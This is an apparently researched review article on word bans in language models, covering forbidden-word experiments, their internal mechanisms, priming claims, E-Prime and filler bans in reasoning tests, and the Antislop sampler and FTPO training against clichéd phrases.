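This test is unusually hard because the ban rules out the correct answer and the one-word limit rules out a paraphrase, which Taboo allows. The model has to find a synonym, give a wrong answer or break the rule. The failure rates are therefore probably higher than a developer would see in ordinary prose, though rates in ordinary prose may vary between prompts in a similar way.

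What they vary with is how likely the word was in the first place. Rana calls this the word's semantic pressure and defines it as the probability that the answer's first word is the forbidden one when there is no ban:

$$P_0 = \sum_{v} P(v \mid x)\; P(\text{word ends} \mid x, v)$$

Here *x* is the plain prompt and *v* runs over the spellings of the word. The second factor makes "Paris" count but not "Parisian". The curve that best fits the 40,000 answers is

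$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76\,P_0}}$$

which rises from 5% at a pressure of 0 to 45% at a pressure of 1. The measured rates are close to it at both ends and flatter in the middle.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
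| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% |

Even at the highest pressure, the model obeyed the ban in more than half of its answers. Pressure predicts averages much better than individual answers, for which the fit has a pseudo-R² of only 0.165 (1 would be perfect).

If the curve held for "Lying to her would be", where "wrong" had a probability of 0.67, an instruction not to use "wrong" would fail about a quarter of the time. So an instruction is least reliable when a mask would distort the answer most.

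### Where the instruction takes effect

For the internal measurements, Rana sorted the prompts by outcome. A prompt counted as a failure if the model used the forbidden word when it always picked the most probable token, which happened on 624 of the 2,500. Prompts with a pressure of 0.8 or more split almost evenly, into 438 failures and 465 successes, and without the ban the two groups were nearly indistinguishable. At the last layer the logit lens gave the word a probability of 0.94 in the failures and 0.93 in the successes. With the ban, the figures were 0.86 and 0.22. (The lens tracks only the word's first token, which other words can share. The probability of the whole word fell by 0.19 in failures and 0.90 in successes.)

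The successes and failures separate only in layers 22 to 27, the last six. Even when the model obeys the ban, the reading for the forbidden word rises until about layer 25 and then falls.

Rana also measured how much each part of a layer raises or lowers the word's logit. Each part adds its result to the residual stream, so multiplying that result by the word's row of the output matrix gives the logits it contributed, if the final rescaling is treated as fixed. The late feed-forward networks raise the forbidden word's logit with or without the ban. Attention in the last few layers lowers it under the ban. At layer 27, on the high-pressure prompts, the feed-forward network added 12.4 logits when the ban failed and 9.7 when it succeeded, while attention subtracted 0.8 and 1.2 respectively.

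A successful ban seems to work mostly by weakening the feed-forward network's push towards the word. That push is about 2.8 logits weaker when the ban succeeds than when it fails, which by itself cuts the word's odds against a token with an unchanged score by a factor of 16. Attention's push differs by only 0.4 logits. But the feed-forward network can only respond to its input, and attention may well have put the information about the ban there.

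The logit lens and these contributions both describe an undisturbed run, so neither can show that the late layers cause the outcome. Activation patching, which swaps activations between runs, can show this, and Rana applied it to 250 prompts. When the ban succeeded, patching in activations from the run without the ban raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 at layers 24 and 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27.

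The figure for layer 27 is guaranteed by the setup: only the output matrix comes after that layer, so the swap restores the probability the word had without the ban. Layer 25 is more informative. After a swap there, the answer position holds activations from a run without the instruction, and only two layers remain. Most of the suppression still happens, so those two layers are enough to read the ban and apply it.

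In failures, the same swap lowered the word's probability by about 0.15 at layers 24 and 25, and by no more than that at later layers. So on balance the instruction had made the word more likely in these prompts, and this effect was complete by about layer 24, before most of the suppression appears in the successes. This is less typical of failures than the sample suggests, because Rana patched equal numbers of prompts from each band of pressure. Only a fifth of the patched failures had a pressure of 0.8 or more, compared with 70% of all failures. At that level the instruction usually lowers the word's probability, but not by enough to stop the model from using it.

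### Does naming a word prime it?

A popular explanation for these failures is that a ban primes the word it names. The idea comes from psychology, where Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported in 1987 that trying not to think of a white bear can make people think of it more.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, claim to find the same thing in language models. They gave nine open models prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep", added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of "sheep" at the end. They report that the instruction made the word more probable in every model but gpt-oss-20b, where the effect was minimal or reversed. However, their baseline is the same kind of prompt with the longest filler text, not a prompt without the ban. The result shows that a word is more probable soon after it appears than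 many hundreds of tokens later, which is to be expected whether or not the prompt forbids it. Some of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, also had no training in following instructions, so "Do not mention sheep" affects them mostly as a mention of sheep.

Mann and colleagues also disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the parallel units that make up each layer's attention) one at a time. The heads that most affected the forbidden word were in layers 8 to 17 of 32, much earlier than Rana's late layers. The two findings may be compatible, since middle layers could move information about the forbidden word that only the last layers turn into a score. Nobody has tested both findings in the same model.

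Rana compared each prompt with and without the ban, which is the comparison needed to test whether a ban makes a word more likely. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures (170) and 13% of successes (about 240), so the model still avoided the word in most of the cases where the ban made it more likely. Part of the gap between the two percentages follows from how failure is defined, because a prompt can fail only if the word's probability under the ban is high, and a high probability is more likely to be above what it was without the ban.

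The best evidence for priming comes from the 1,004 low-pressure prompts. In 62 of them, a word with a probability below 0.2 became the model's answer once the prompt forbade it, and its probability rose by 0.41 on average. In the other 942, the word's probability fell by 0.02 on average. These changes nearly cancel out, so the average probability across all the low-pressure prompts stayed about the same. But priming may not be the only cause of the 62 failures. The model was unlikely to produce the expected answer on these prompts, and the ban supplies it. For example, when a prompt asks for a country's capital, forbidding the answer supplies the name to a model that hasn't learned it.

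Another proposed sign of priming is that the model attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". It did so in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this can't be what makes an instruction fail. The first version of Rana's paper did not report the rate for successes. The revised version adds it, lists several errors in the earlier measurements and reports new runs of every experiment.

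These results come from one researcher's work on one fairly small model, with one-word answers. The instruction was in the user's message, next to the question, but a developer would usually put it in the system prompt. Rana suggests that a ban which doesn't name the word, such as "Do not mention any cities", might avoid priming, but leaves that for others to test.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested something close to it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 136 short tasks, such as "Describe an arctic environment", each in five versions. One version added nothing, one asked the model to include a white bear, and the other three banned mentioning a white bear, "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or something unrelated, such as flowers. The concept appeared by name in 10.0% of texts when the prompt added nothing, 12.3%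 when it banned something unrelated, and none when it banned the concept by name or by description. The researchers say they excluded texts that broke the ban from their analyses, which may partly explain the zeros, but these results show no sign that naming the word backfired.

Texts written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than texts written without one. When the prompt forbade any mention of self-harm, for instance, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The difference on the similarity measure was 0.012, and it was the same size whether the ban named the concept or described it. If this drift is a kind of priming, leaving the word out of the instruction doesn't prevent it.

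Ramnauth and Scassellati also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate from the activations whether a text involves a given concept. At the last position, the banned concept was easiest to detect around layer 3 and faded in deeper layers. In an average over all positions, it stayed detectable through nearly the whole network. This is expected, because that average includes the instruction's tokens, which name or describe the concept. In both cases the signal was generally stronger when the prompt asked for the concept than when it forbade it. A full white-bear effect would require the opposite, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't find one. They also describe their evidence as correlational.

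### Telling a model not to think about a word

An instruction can also be about the model's internal computation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. The output is the same sentence either way, so any difference has to be internal. To measure it, Lindsey took the direction of the activations when a model is about to talk about aquariums, and checked how closely the activations on each token of the sentence matched it. He used the directions for unrelated words as a baseline.

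Every model represented the word more strongly under "think about" than under "don't think about". In most models, the representation was still stronger than the baseline under "don't think about". It is hard to tell whether the prohibition caused this, because "aquariums" appears in the prompt and the baseline words don't, and simply mentioning a word might have the same effect.

When the prompt instead contained "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", the gap in Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller or absent, so the difference between the two instructions doesn't come only from one of them being negative. But promising a reward for thinking about the word, or for not thinking about it, worked about as well as a direct order.

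The gap typically opened in the second half of the network and narrowed towards the end. In Claude Opus 4.1, the word's trace fell to the baseline by the last layer, but in the older Claude 3 models it was still there, which Lindsey interprets as an impulse to say the word. So even if a developer checking a ban finds no trace of the word in the output or the final layer, the concept may still have been active in earlier layers.

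In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later paper from Anthropic, researchers read a Claude model's intermediate layers with a refined version of the logit lens. When the model failed to suppress a thought that the prompt had forbidden, the word "damn" appeared in the reading. This suggests that the model represents the failure as well as the forbidden thought. It doesn't prove that the model was annoyed, because the lens only lists words that the activations make the model more likely to say at some point.

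### Named words and their neighbours

The experiments so far involved short texts. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, audited an AI companion called Lita that chatted with nine of their colleagues in Japanese for about a month. Lita ran on Qwen3-Next, an open model with 80 billion weights, and its prompt described a casual child who writes one or two sentences at a time. Lita's writing was too poetic in early trials, so the developers added the instruction "do not become poem-like". When that wasn't enough, they listed banned expressions, eventually nine, with worked examples.

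This prompt applied to Lita's messages but not to the private notes that the same model wrote about what it had noticed in itself, so the two can be compared. The table also counts sensory words, such as words for sounds, which the prompt didn't list.

| | Texts with a listed expression | Sensory words per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Lita's replies (ban applied) | 1.1% | 5.35 |
| Messages Lita started (ban applied) | 0.9% | 5.46 |
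| Lita's private notes (no ban) | 17.4% | 10.62 |
| Participants' messages | 0.0% | 2.50 |

The listed expressions appeared 9 to 15 times less often per character in Lita's messages than in its notes. The list may not explain all of this difference, because the messages and notes are different kinds of text. Notes about oneself invite a more literary style, and the unlisted sensory words were also twice as common there. If that doubling reflects only the kind of text, the list would account for a factor of roughly 5 to 8.

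Sensory words were still a little over twice as common in Lita's messages as in the participants' own. Words for sounds appeared in 18.2% of the messages Lita started and 3.5% of the participants', and one participant complained of a fixation on sound. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were colleagues chatting at work, while Lita is a fictional child, and because the researchers chose the sensory categories after a participant's criticism. The researchers also did not see the model's activations, so the audit can't show whether the prompt changed anything besides word choice. Ellipses were on the prompt's banned list too, but 13.0% of replies contained one.

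Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that a model can avoid the words on a list without changing its register. The early trials suggest the same. The developers found that an instruction against the style as a whole had too little effect, and the list they added mainly removed the words on it.

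## Whether a ban in the prompt changes reasoning or only wording

Long before language models existed, some people wanted to improve thinking by removing words from English. In 1965 David Bourland published a proposal for E-Prime, English without any form of the verb "to be". He built on the work of Alfred Korzybski, who thought that ordinary grammar leads people to mistake descriptions for the things they describe. E-Prime forbids "this code is buggy" and "this is wrong", so a writer has to spell out the problem, perhaps that the code gives the wrong output for a certain input.

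Jehu-Appiah (2026) applied this idea to language models in *Umwelt Engineering*. (Biologists use "Umwelt" to mean the part of the world that an animal can perceive.) He argues that people can think in images or feelings and find the words later, but a language model reasons only in the text it produces. In his view, a model's words "are the thinking", so banning a word also removes a way of thinking.

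This claim is too strong, because some of the computation behind a word still happens when software blocks the word, as with "wait". But a weaker version is plausible, since a sentence written without "is" could lead to a different next step.

### The first study

Jehu-Appiah tested three small commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) on 130 questions. The questions covered syllogisms, causal reasoning, analogies, classification, mathematical word problems, ethical dilemmas and "epistemic calibration", or judging how much confidence a claim deserves. Each question had one correct answer, which was "valid" or "invalid" for syllogisms and a letter from A to D for the rest.

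Each model answered each question four times under each of three system prompts. The control prompt banned nothing, the second required E-Prime, and the third, called No-Have, banned "to have" as a main verb but allowed it in phrases like "has completed". A program could score 4,344 of the answers.

Accuracy was 83.5% in the control, 85.4% under E-Prime and 88.6% under No-Have. The biggest change was in the ethical dilemmas, where accuracy rose from 76.6% to 92.1% under E-Prime and 95.6% under No-Have. E-Prime also raised causal reasoning from 76.7% to 90.8%, but lowered epistemic calibration from 68.7% to 63.0%.

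The study had no active control, a comparison prompt that matches the treatment in everything except the ban. The two bans came with longer and more demanding instructions than the control, and any demanding instruction might have helped. Jehu-Appiah calls this the study's main limitation but argues that the two bans can partly serve as controls for each other, since their prompts were about equally elaborate. If only elaborateness mattered, they should have had similar effects, but No-Have raised epistemic calibration by 7.4 points while E-Prime lowered it by 5.7.

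However, all of E-Prime's loss came from GPT-4o-mini, whose calibration score fell from 53.8% to 26.2%, while the other two models improved. The loss also shrank to 1.7 points among answers that fully obeyed the ban. Most of No-Have's ethical gain also came from one model, Gemini, which rose from 41.7% to 88.0%. GPT-4o-mini and Haiku had started above 90% and had little room to improve.

There are two further problems with attributing these results to missing words. The models broke the E-Prime ban in 51.9% of their answers, compared with 7.2% for No-Have. The E-Prime prompt also told the models to "restructure your reasoning", so any change in their reasoning may have come from that instruction.

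In a second experiment, 16 copies of Haiku, each under a different prompt, looked for 51 known findings in 17 debugging problems. None beat the unrestricted copy, which found 88.2%. The E-Prime copy found 80.4%. Three of the copies together found all 51, which Jehu-Appiah attributes to their different linguistic worlds. But this compares three attempts with one, and the median trio of the 560 possible found 96.1%. A fair comparison would pool three unrestricted attempts.

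### The second study and its controls

A few days later, *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (Jehu-Appiah, 2026) reported a larger experiment designed to close the gap. It used the same seven kinds of question and six models, adding Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two new prompts.

One prompt banned 20 filler words, including "very", "just", "basically" and "definitely". Like E-Prime, this ban makes a model avoid particular words, but it removes none that a logical argument needs. Jehu-Appiah predicted that the filler ban would have no effect, as it should if E-Prime works by removing "to be".

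The other new prompt banned no words and told the model to check its assumptions, consider alternatives and verify each step. Comparing a word ban with this reflective prompt shows whether the ban helps more than a request to think carefully. No-Have again allowed a comparison between banning one common verb and banning another, but this time it also banned "have" as an auxiliary.

He planned to collect 15,600 answers, four per question from each model under each prompt. After he removed duplicates, second attempts, answers without a recognisable choice and answers that broke a ban, 11,919 were left. The table leaves out syllogisms and mathematics, where the control already scored above 92% and little changed.

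| % correct | Control | E-Prime | Reflective prompt | No "to have" | Filler ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven tasks | 83.0 | 86.7 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 75.3 | 88.7 | 86.4 | 93.5 | 90.3 |
| Causal reasoning | 75.3 | 80.0 | 85.3 | 80.0 | 83.9 |
| Epistemic calibration | 64.7 | 74.5 | 83.2 | 72.4 | 77.1 |
| Classification | 91.5 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
| Analogies | 79.7 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 80.4 |

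E-Prime was supposed to help with ethical dilemmas by blocking "this is wrong", and it improved scores by 13 points. But the ban on filler words, which still allows that phrase, improved them by 15, so a model can make this gain without the phrase being blocked.

The contrast between the two verb bans, which had been the best argument for the theory, also disappeared in the second study. Both bans raised epistemic calibration, and models scored the same in causal reasoning under either one. In the first study, Haiku and GPT-4o-mini had shown nearly opposite patterns of gains and losses under E-Prime (a correlation of −0.75 across the seven tasks). Jehu-Appiah took this as a sign that each model has its own linguistic world. In the second study, the correlation for that pair was −0.10, and the average over all 15 pairs of models was 0.005. Jehu-Appiah concludes that his theory was wrong.

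### The argument for output regularisation

In machine learning, regularisation usually means restraining a model during training so that it doesn't fit its examples too closely. Jehu-Appiah borrows the term for his new explanation, in which a word ban restrains the output. He argues that it hardly matters which words are banned, because all four prompts beat the control on average. Longer answers can't explain the improvement, because the bans made answers shorter. On ethical dilemmas, the average fell from 486 words to between 352 and 409. Every ban makes the model keep monitoring its output for forbidden words, and he suggests that this load pulls it away from fluent but shallow stock answers. Drastic bans help less because they require more disruptive rewording. Avoiding "is" often means rebuilding the whole sentence, rather than changing one word as with "very".

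All the constraints help on average across the models, but not every constraint helps every model. Jehu-Appiah nevertheless writes that all six models show the same pattern.

| % correct, all tasks | Control | E-Prime | Reflective prompt | No "to have" | Filler ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9 | 95.4 | 97.2 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
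| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 74.0 | 88.3 | 80.2 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8 | 64.4 | 50.9 | 73.1 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 88.9 | 83.3 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 79.3 | 86.9 | 80.5 | 82.7 |

GPT-4o-mini did worse under all three word bans than under the control. Most of the filler ban's gain came from Claude Sonnet 4 and the two Gemini models.

The claim that deeper bans help less is also shaky. Jehu-Appiah ranks the prompts from deepest to shallowest as E-Prime, No-Have, reflective prompt and filler ban, and says that each shallower prompt produced a larger gain. But No-Have gained more than the reflective prompt. The three word bans do follow the predicted order, but three results would do so by chance one time in six. In Claude Sonnet 4 the order is reversed, with the reflective prompt first and the filler ban last. Sonnet's scores under the three bans are within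 a point of each other, so the reversal may be noise, but its results don't support the depth pattern.

The inference from "bans help" to "monitoring helps" has the least support, because nobody measured monitoring. Accuracy rose by four points even with the reflective prompt, which gives the model no forbidden words to look for. The filler ban's prompt is also longer than the control's and suggests more precise wording, and its list includes "somewhat", "fairly" and "certainly", which matter when the task is to judge confidence. According to the description of the method, the control has no additional instruction, but the appendix includes one that asks for natural English and thorough reasoning.

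A mask on the same 20 words would be a useful comparison, since it removes the words without giving the model anything to monitor. If accuracy rose just as much, monitoring couldn't explain the gain.

Adding constraints to a prompt can make a model fail a task it has already solved, which contradicts the practical advice that any constraint is better than none. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took tasks that a model had solved and derived five constraints from its successful answer, such as its length, its method and words it had or hadn't used. When they set the tasks again with these constraints added, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of the tasks on average, and GPT-4.1-mini solved 76.3%.

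Since this test uses only tasks the model had already solved, scores can only fall, and a model would probably fail some of those tasks on any second attempt. Qi and colleagues therefore also tested a paraphrase of the same length as the constrained version. On mathematics, six models kept 93% to 98% of their successes with the paraphrase and 87% to 91% with the constraints. The difference of three to eight points is a better estimate of the harm. The constrained version imposed five constraints at once, most of them unrelated to vocabulary, so a short word ban may well do less harm. The test also can't detect tasks that a constraint would have helped a model solve.

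### How much of the gain is real

Discarding answers that broke a ban could inflate the scores, because harder questions lead to more violations. This hardly matters for the filler ban, where accuracy is 89.0% with those answers and 89.7% without them. Models that broke the ban got feedback and a second attempt only under E-Prime, where this happened in 45.6% of cases. The main analysis drops all of these cases, and so does the column that Jehu-Appiah labels "all trials". Adding the second attempts back from his supplementary figures gives an accuracy of 86.3% instead of 86.7%. The omission therefore barely changes the average, but it leaves only 70 E-Prime answers on syllogisms, compared with 402 in the control.

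The main tests also treat answers as independent, although up to 24 in each condition come from the same question. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites an analysis of language-model tests in which allowing for related questions made the standard errors up to three times larger. When Jehu-Appiah reran the comparison with answers grouped by question, all four prompts still beat the control, both overall and on the ethical dilemmas. Across 129 questions, the filler ban's average gain was 4.6 points with a standard deviation of 12.2, which makes the standard error about 1.1, so repetition doesn't explain the gain on these questions. But the answers come from only six models, which responded very differently, so a developer can't assume that another model would benefit.

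The scoring is a bigger worry. A program searched each response for the chosen letter. If it found no explicit statement such as "the best answer is B", it took the last letter in bold or the last letter with a bracket. A response that favoured B and then went through the faults of C and D could count as D. In Sonnet's answers to the ethical dilemmas, the control responses had an average of 23.8 list items, headings and similar markers, while the other four conditions had between 9 and 13. Less formatting could have made the chosen letter easier to find, which would raise accuracy in those four conditions even if reasoning had not improved.

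Jehu-Appiah manually checked the program that detects forbidden filler words and found that only 8 of 29 flags were correct. He then fixed the program, but he reports no similar check of the one that extracts answers.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro also suggest a measurement problem. In the control it scored 15 points below Flash Lite, a much smaller model of the same generation, and only 182 of its 520 planned answers reached the analysis. One possible cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens per response, which a reasoning model can use up before it answers. If so, anything that shortened the response would help, as with the ban on "wait". Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with the other five models weighted equally, the average is 84.8% for the control and between 88.0% and 90.5% for the other prompts. So this model doesn't account for the overall gain, but without it the gaps between the prompts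 become small.

Scoring answers by pattern matching can also exaggerate harm. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) combined formatting requirements with arithmetic problems and took the last number in each response as the answer. Kutomanov cites its result that one model's accuracy dropped from 93% to 27%. Some of that drop could come from responses that solved the problem correctly but then gave another number because the format required it.

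Jehu-Appiah wrote both studies alone, and the second does not independently replicate the first. He recorded and dated his predictions before scoring the answers, and he published the result that refuted them. This makes it less likely that he deliberately selected results, but it doesn't rule out a mistake in the shared questions or in the scoring.

### Wording, reasoning and values

There is good evidence that a ban in the prompt changes wording. Most answers obeyed the No-Have and filler bans, and answers also became shorter and had fewer lists. Style doesn't always change along with the words, as with Lita, the companion that Ikeda and Ishikawa audited.

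It is less certain whether the bans improve reasoning. Accuracy is relevant evidence, but the scoring problem would have to be ruled out first. Jehu-Appiah also looked at how Sonnet argued in the ethical dilemmas, using one response to each of 15 questions per prompt. In the control, 6 of the 15 responses criticised at least one option before choosing, compared with 9 under the filler ban and 13 under the reflective prompt. The responses also drew on fewer ethical theories, averaging 1.3 to 1.7 instead of 2.2. These counts are small, and a program produced them by matching phrases. They also describe the written argument, which may not be what produced the choice. Comparing activations with and without the ban could help settle that, but only in models whose internals researchers can inspect.

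Neither study tests whether a ban changes what a model values. The ethical dilemmas each have one "correct" letter, and Jehu-Appiah doesn't explain how he chose it or which moral view it reflects. In the first study, Haiku picked that letter about 98% of the time without any ban, so most of the questions were probably not dilemmas for it. When another model's score rises from 75% to 90%, it may have reasoned better, stated its answer more clearly, or shifted towards the moral view behind the answer key, and the score doesn't show which.

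A test of values would need questions without a correct answer. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapts a psychological questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes and compares the responses of 15 models with those of the general population and moral scholars. Researchers could give the same questionnaire to a model with and without a word ban. They would need several versions of each prompt, because small differences in phrasing can change models' moral judgments. They would also need to test a ban on filler words, to see whether any shift depends on which words are banned.

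## Training words out: stock phrases and secret words

A ban trained into the weights might only lower a word's score at the last step, or it might also weaken the computation that leads to the word. Two groups of researchers have trained words out of models, one to get rid of clichés and the other to create models that don't reveal a secret word.

### A list of clichés

Fiction by language models contains a great many women called Elara and voices barely above a whisper. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, measured this by having models write 2,000 pieces each from Reddit's creative-writing prompts. For every word or phrase *p*, they divided its frequency in the model's text by its frequency in human writing:

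$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, wrote "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do, and "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often. The count skips small words, so the second phrase covers "heart hammered against her ribs". In a comparison of 67 models, all but one had "flickered" among their 120 most overused words.

The words and phrases with the highest ratios go on a ban list. A list of 2,000 entries has room for 1,000 single words, 500 pairs and 500 triples. Paech and colleagues also made lists of 4,000 and 8,000 entries, and used them to compare a plain token ban, a program that backs up and rewrites, and two kinds of training.

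The plain ban subtracts 100 from the logit of the first token of every entry, at every position in the text. Like the fixed mask in the Taboo study, it therefore blocks many unrelated words. With 8,000 entries, Gemma's score for writing quality fell from 67.8 to 28 out of 100, and its text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

Most of this damage comes from the crude matching, since other methods removed the same phrases without causing it. The narrower mask that Yu and colleagues used on reflection words would probably have done much better, but Paech and colleagues didn't test one.

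### Backing up and trying again

The Antislop sampler backs up like the program in the Taboo study, but it can handle whole phrases, and it lowers the probability of the first token instead of blocking it:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The developer sets the strength *s* between 0 and 1. At full strength, the token keeps a ten-billionth of its probability, which in practice rules it out. The program then draws again, only from tokens whose probability is at least a certain fraction of the top token's. If the same token comes up again, the program accepts it and stops checking for that phrase at that position, to avoid looping forever.

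Paech and colleagues describe a case where a banned word should be allowed. A user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", only 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. That is still about 20 times the probability of "Mural", so a cutoff at one tenth of the top probability excludes "Mural", and the essay begins with the banned word. In a story where several other nouns would fit, the same setting would usually remove "tapestry", whereas a mask would remove it in both cases.

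The sampler can also ban a sentence pattern, which has no token of its own. Paech and colleagues wrote search patterns for the "It's not X, it's Y" construction, and Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, stopped producing it.

This control is slow, because the program may back up hundreds of times in a single text. Tokens produced per second fell by 69% with 1,000 entries and by 96% with 8,000, so a text takes about three times as long with the shorter list and 25 times as long with the longer one. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures because few developers would ban 8,000 phrases and because their program loses extra time by checking text in chunks instead of token by token. The slowdown is still their main reason for training the ban into the model.

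### Training on one token

Like supervised fine-tuning, preference training uses a fixed set of examples, but each example includes a response to avoid as well as one to prefer. It therefore directly lowers the probability of the forbidden word.

Paech and colleagues devised a version called Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). The sampler produces a training example whenever it backs up. Each example contains an unfinished text, such as "Once upon a time, Princess"; the rejected token that began the banned phrase, here "Elara"; and several plausible alternatives from the model's predictions, such as "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The example includes no later text, and training adjusts only the prediction for the next token.

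The main part of the loss compares each alternative *c* with the rejected token *r*. If $g_c = z_c - z_r$ is the difference between their logits, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\left(1 + e^{\,m - g_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

where *m* is the lead that an alternative should reach, 2 logits by default. The weight $w_c$ equals $(m - g_c)/m$, limited to values between 0 and 1.

Suppose "Elara" has a logit of 6 and "Nadia" a logit of 4. "Nadia" trails by 2, so it contributes a loss of log(1 + *e*⁴), or 4.02, at full weight. When "Nadia" leads by one logit, the loss is 1.31 and the weight is one half. When it leads by two, "Nadia" is 7.4 times as probable as "Elara", the weight is zero, and training stops pushing the pair apart. Training then acts only on alternatives that have not reached that lead.

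Two more terms limit other changes by comparing the logits with those of the model before training, $z^{\text{ref}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\left(|z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\, 0\right)^2 + \lambda_2 \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \left(z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}\right)^2$$

*T* contains the rejected token and its alternatives, which can move by up to $\tau$ without adding to the loss. *N* contains the rest of the vocabulary, where any movement adds to the loss.

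The usual KL term compares probabilities, which shift for the other tokens when one token is suppressed. If the probability of "Elara" drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the combined probability of the other tokens rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so their probabilities rise ninefold on average even if none of their logits has changed. A KL term would count this as drift and push on unrelated logits to counteract it. Comparing logits avoids this side effect.

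Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is the standard method, and Paech and colleagues trained it on the same examples with one alternative each. For a single token, the softmax denominators cancel and DPO's loss simplifies to

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\left[(z_c - z_r) - (z_c^{\text{ref}} - z_r^{\text{ref}})\right]}\right)$$

This loss depends only on the gap between the two tokens, so a given gap produces the same loss whether the alternative rose or both tokens fell. It also doesn't constrain the rest of the vocabulary. Because the loss never reaches zero, there is always some pressure to widen the gap.

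The limits in FTPO were necessary. In a run with default settings, the rejected tokens lost 3.9 logits on average, the alternatives gained 1.2, and the remaining tokens lost 0.3. That makes an alternative about 170 times as likely as before, relative to a rejected token. When Paech and colleagues raised the target lead from 2 to 16, the model used 98% fewer banned phrases, but its writing score dropped to 20 and it repeated single words. When they removed the term for the set *T*, the score dropped to 40 and the rest of the vocabulary lost 3.2 logits.

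The sampler picks alternatives by probability, regardless of meaning, which is a weakness for other uses. Meaning matters little when the model is naming a princess, because any name will do. But after "Lying to her would be", the same procedure could reject "wrong" and accept both "harmful" and "fine", and training would then promote both. A developer who wanted to keep the model's judgment would have to choose the alternatives by hand.

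### Suppression and writing quality

The table shows Gemma 3 12B before and after training. "Banned phrases removed" is the drop in their frequency compared with the original model. GPT-5 scored writing quality on criteria such as coherence, repetition and grammar. Claude Sonnet 4 scored stories of about 30,000 tokens. GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

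| Gemma 3 12B | Banned phrases removed, % | Writing quality | Long stories | GSM8K, % | MMLU, % | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 67.8 | 51.3 | 88.8 | 59.0 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 entries | 92.4 | 68.9 | 47.5 | 87.6 | 55.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 entries | 90.2 | 67.3 | 49.4 | 88.0 | 56.5 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 entries | 83.4 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 88.9 | 59.2 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 entries | 82.0 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 84.7 | 54.1 | 91 |
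| DPO, 4,000 entries | 80.6 | 58.2 | 34.8 | 86.1 | 54.9 | 82 |
| DPO, 8,000 entries | 81.4 | 54.6 | 26.9 | 86.4 | 57.1 | 74 |

At full strength, the sampler removed every banned phrase and slightly improved the writing quality score. FTPO came close without slowing the model down. DPO removed somewhat fewer phrases and did much more damage, especially in long stories, where repetition builds up.

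The benchmark scores are harder to interpret. With both methods, longer ban lists went with higher scores on GSM8K and MMLU, although one would expect longer lists to do more harm. Scores probably vary by a few points between training runs, so FTPO's three-point loss on MMLU with the shortest list and its recovery with the longest may not mean much.

DPO's poor results also depend partly on its settings. The setting $\beta$ controls how quickly the pressure fades as the gap grows, and the table uses 0.1. At 1.0, on a list of 1,000 entries, DPO lost less than 1% in quality but removed only 74.7% of the banned phrases, compared with FTPO's 94.4%.

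Paech and colleagues had no human readers score the texts and leave that to others. The scores also can't show whether the writing became less clichéd or just clichéd in other ways. According to a comment in the published configuration, extra rounds catch overused phrases that emerge after the first ones are banned.

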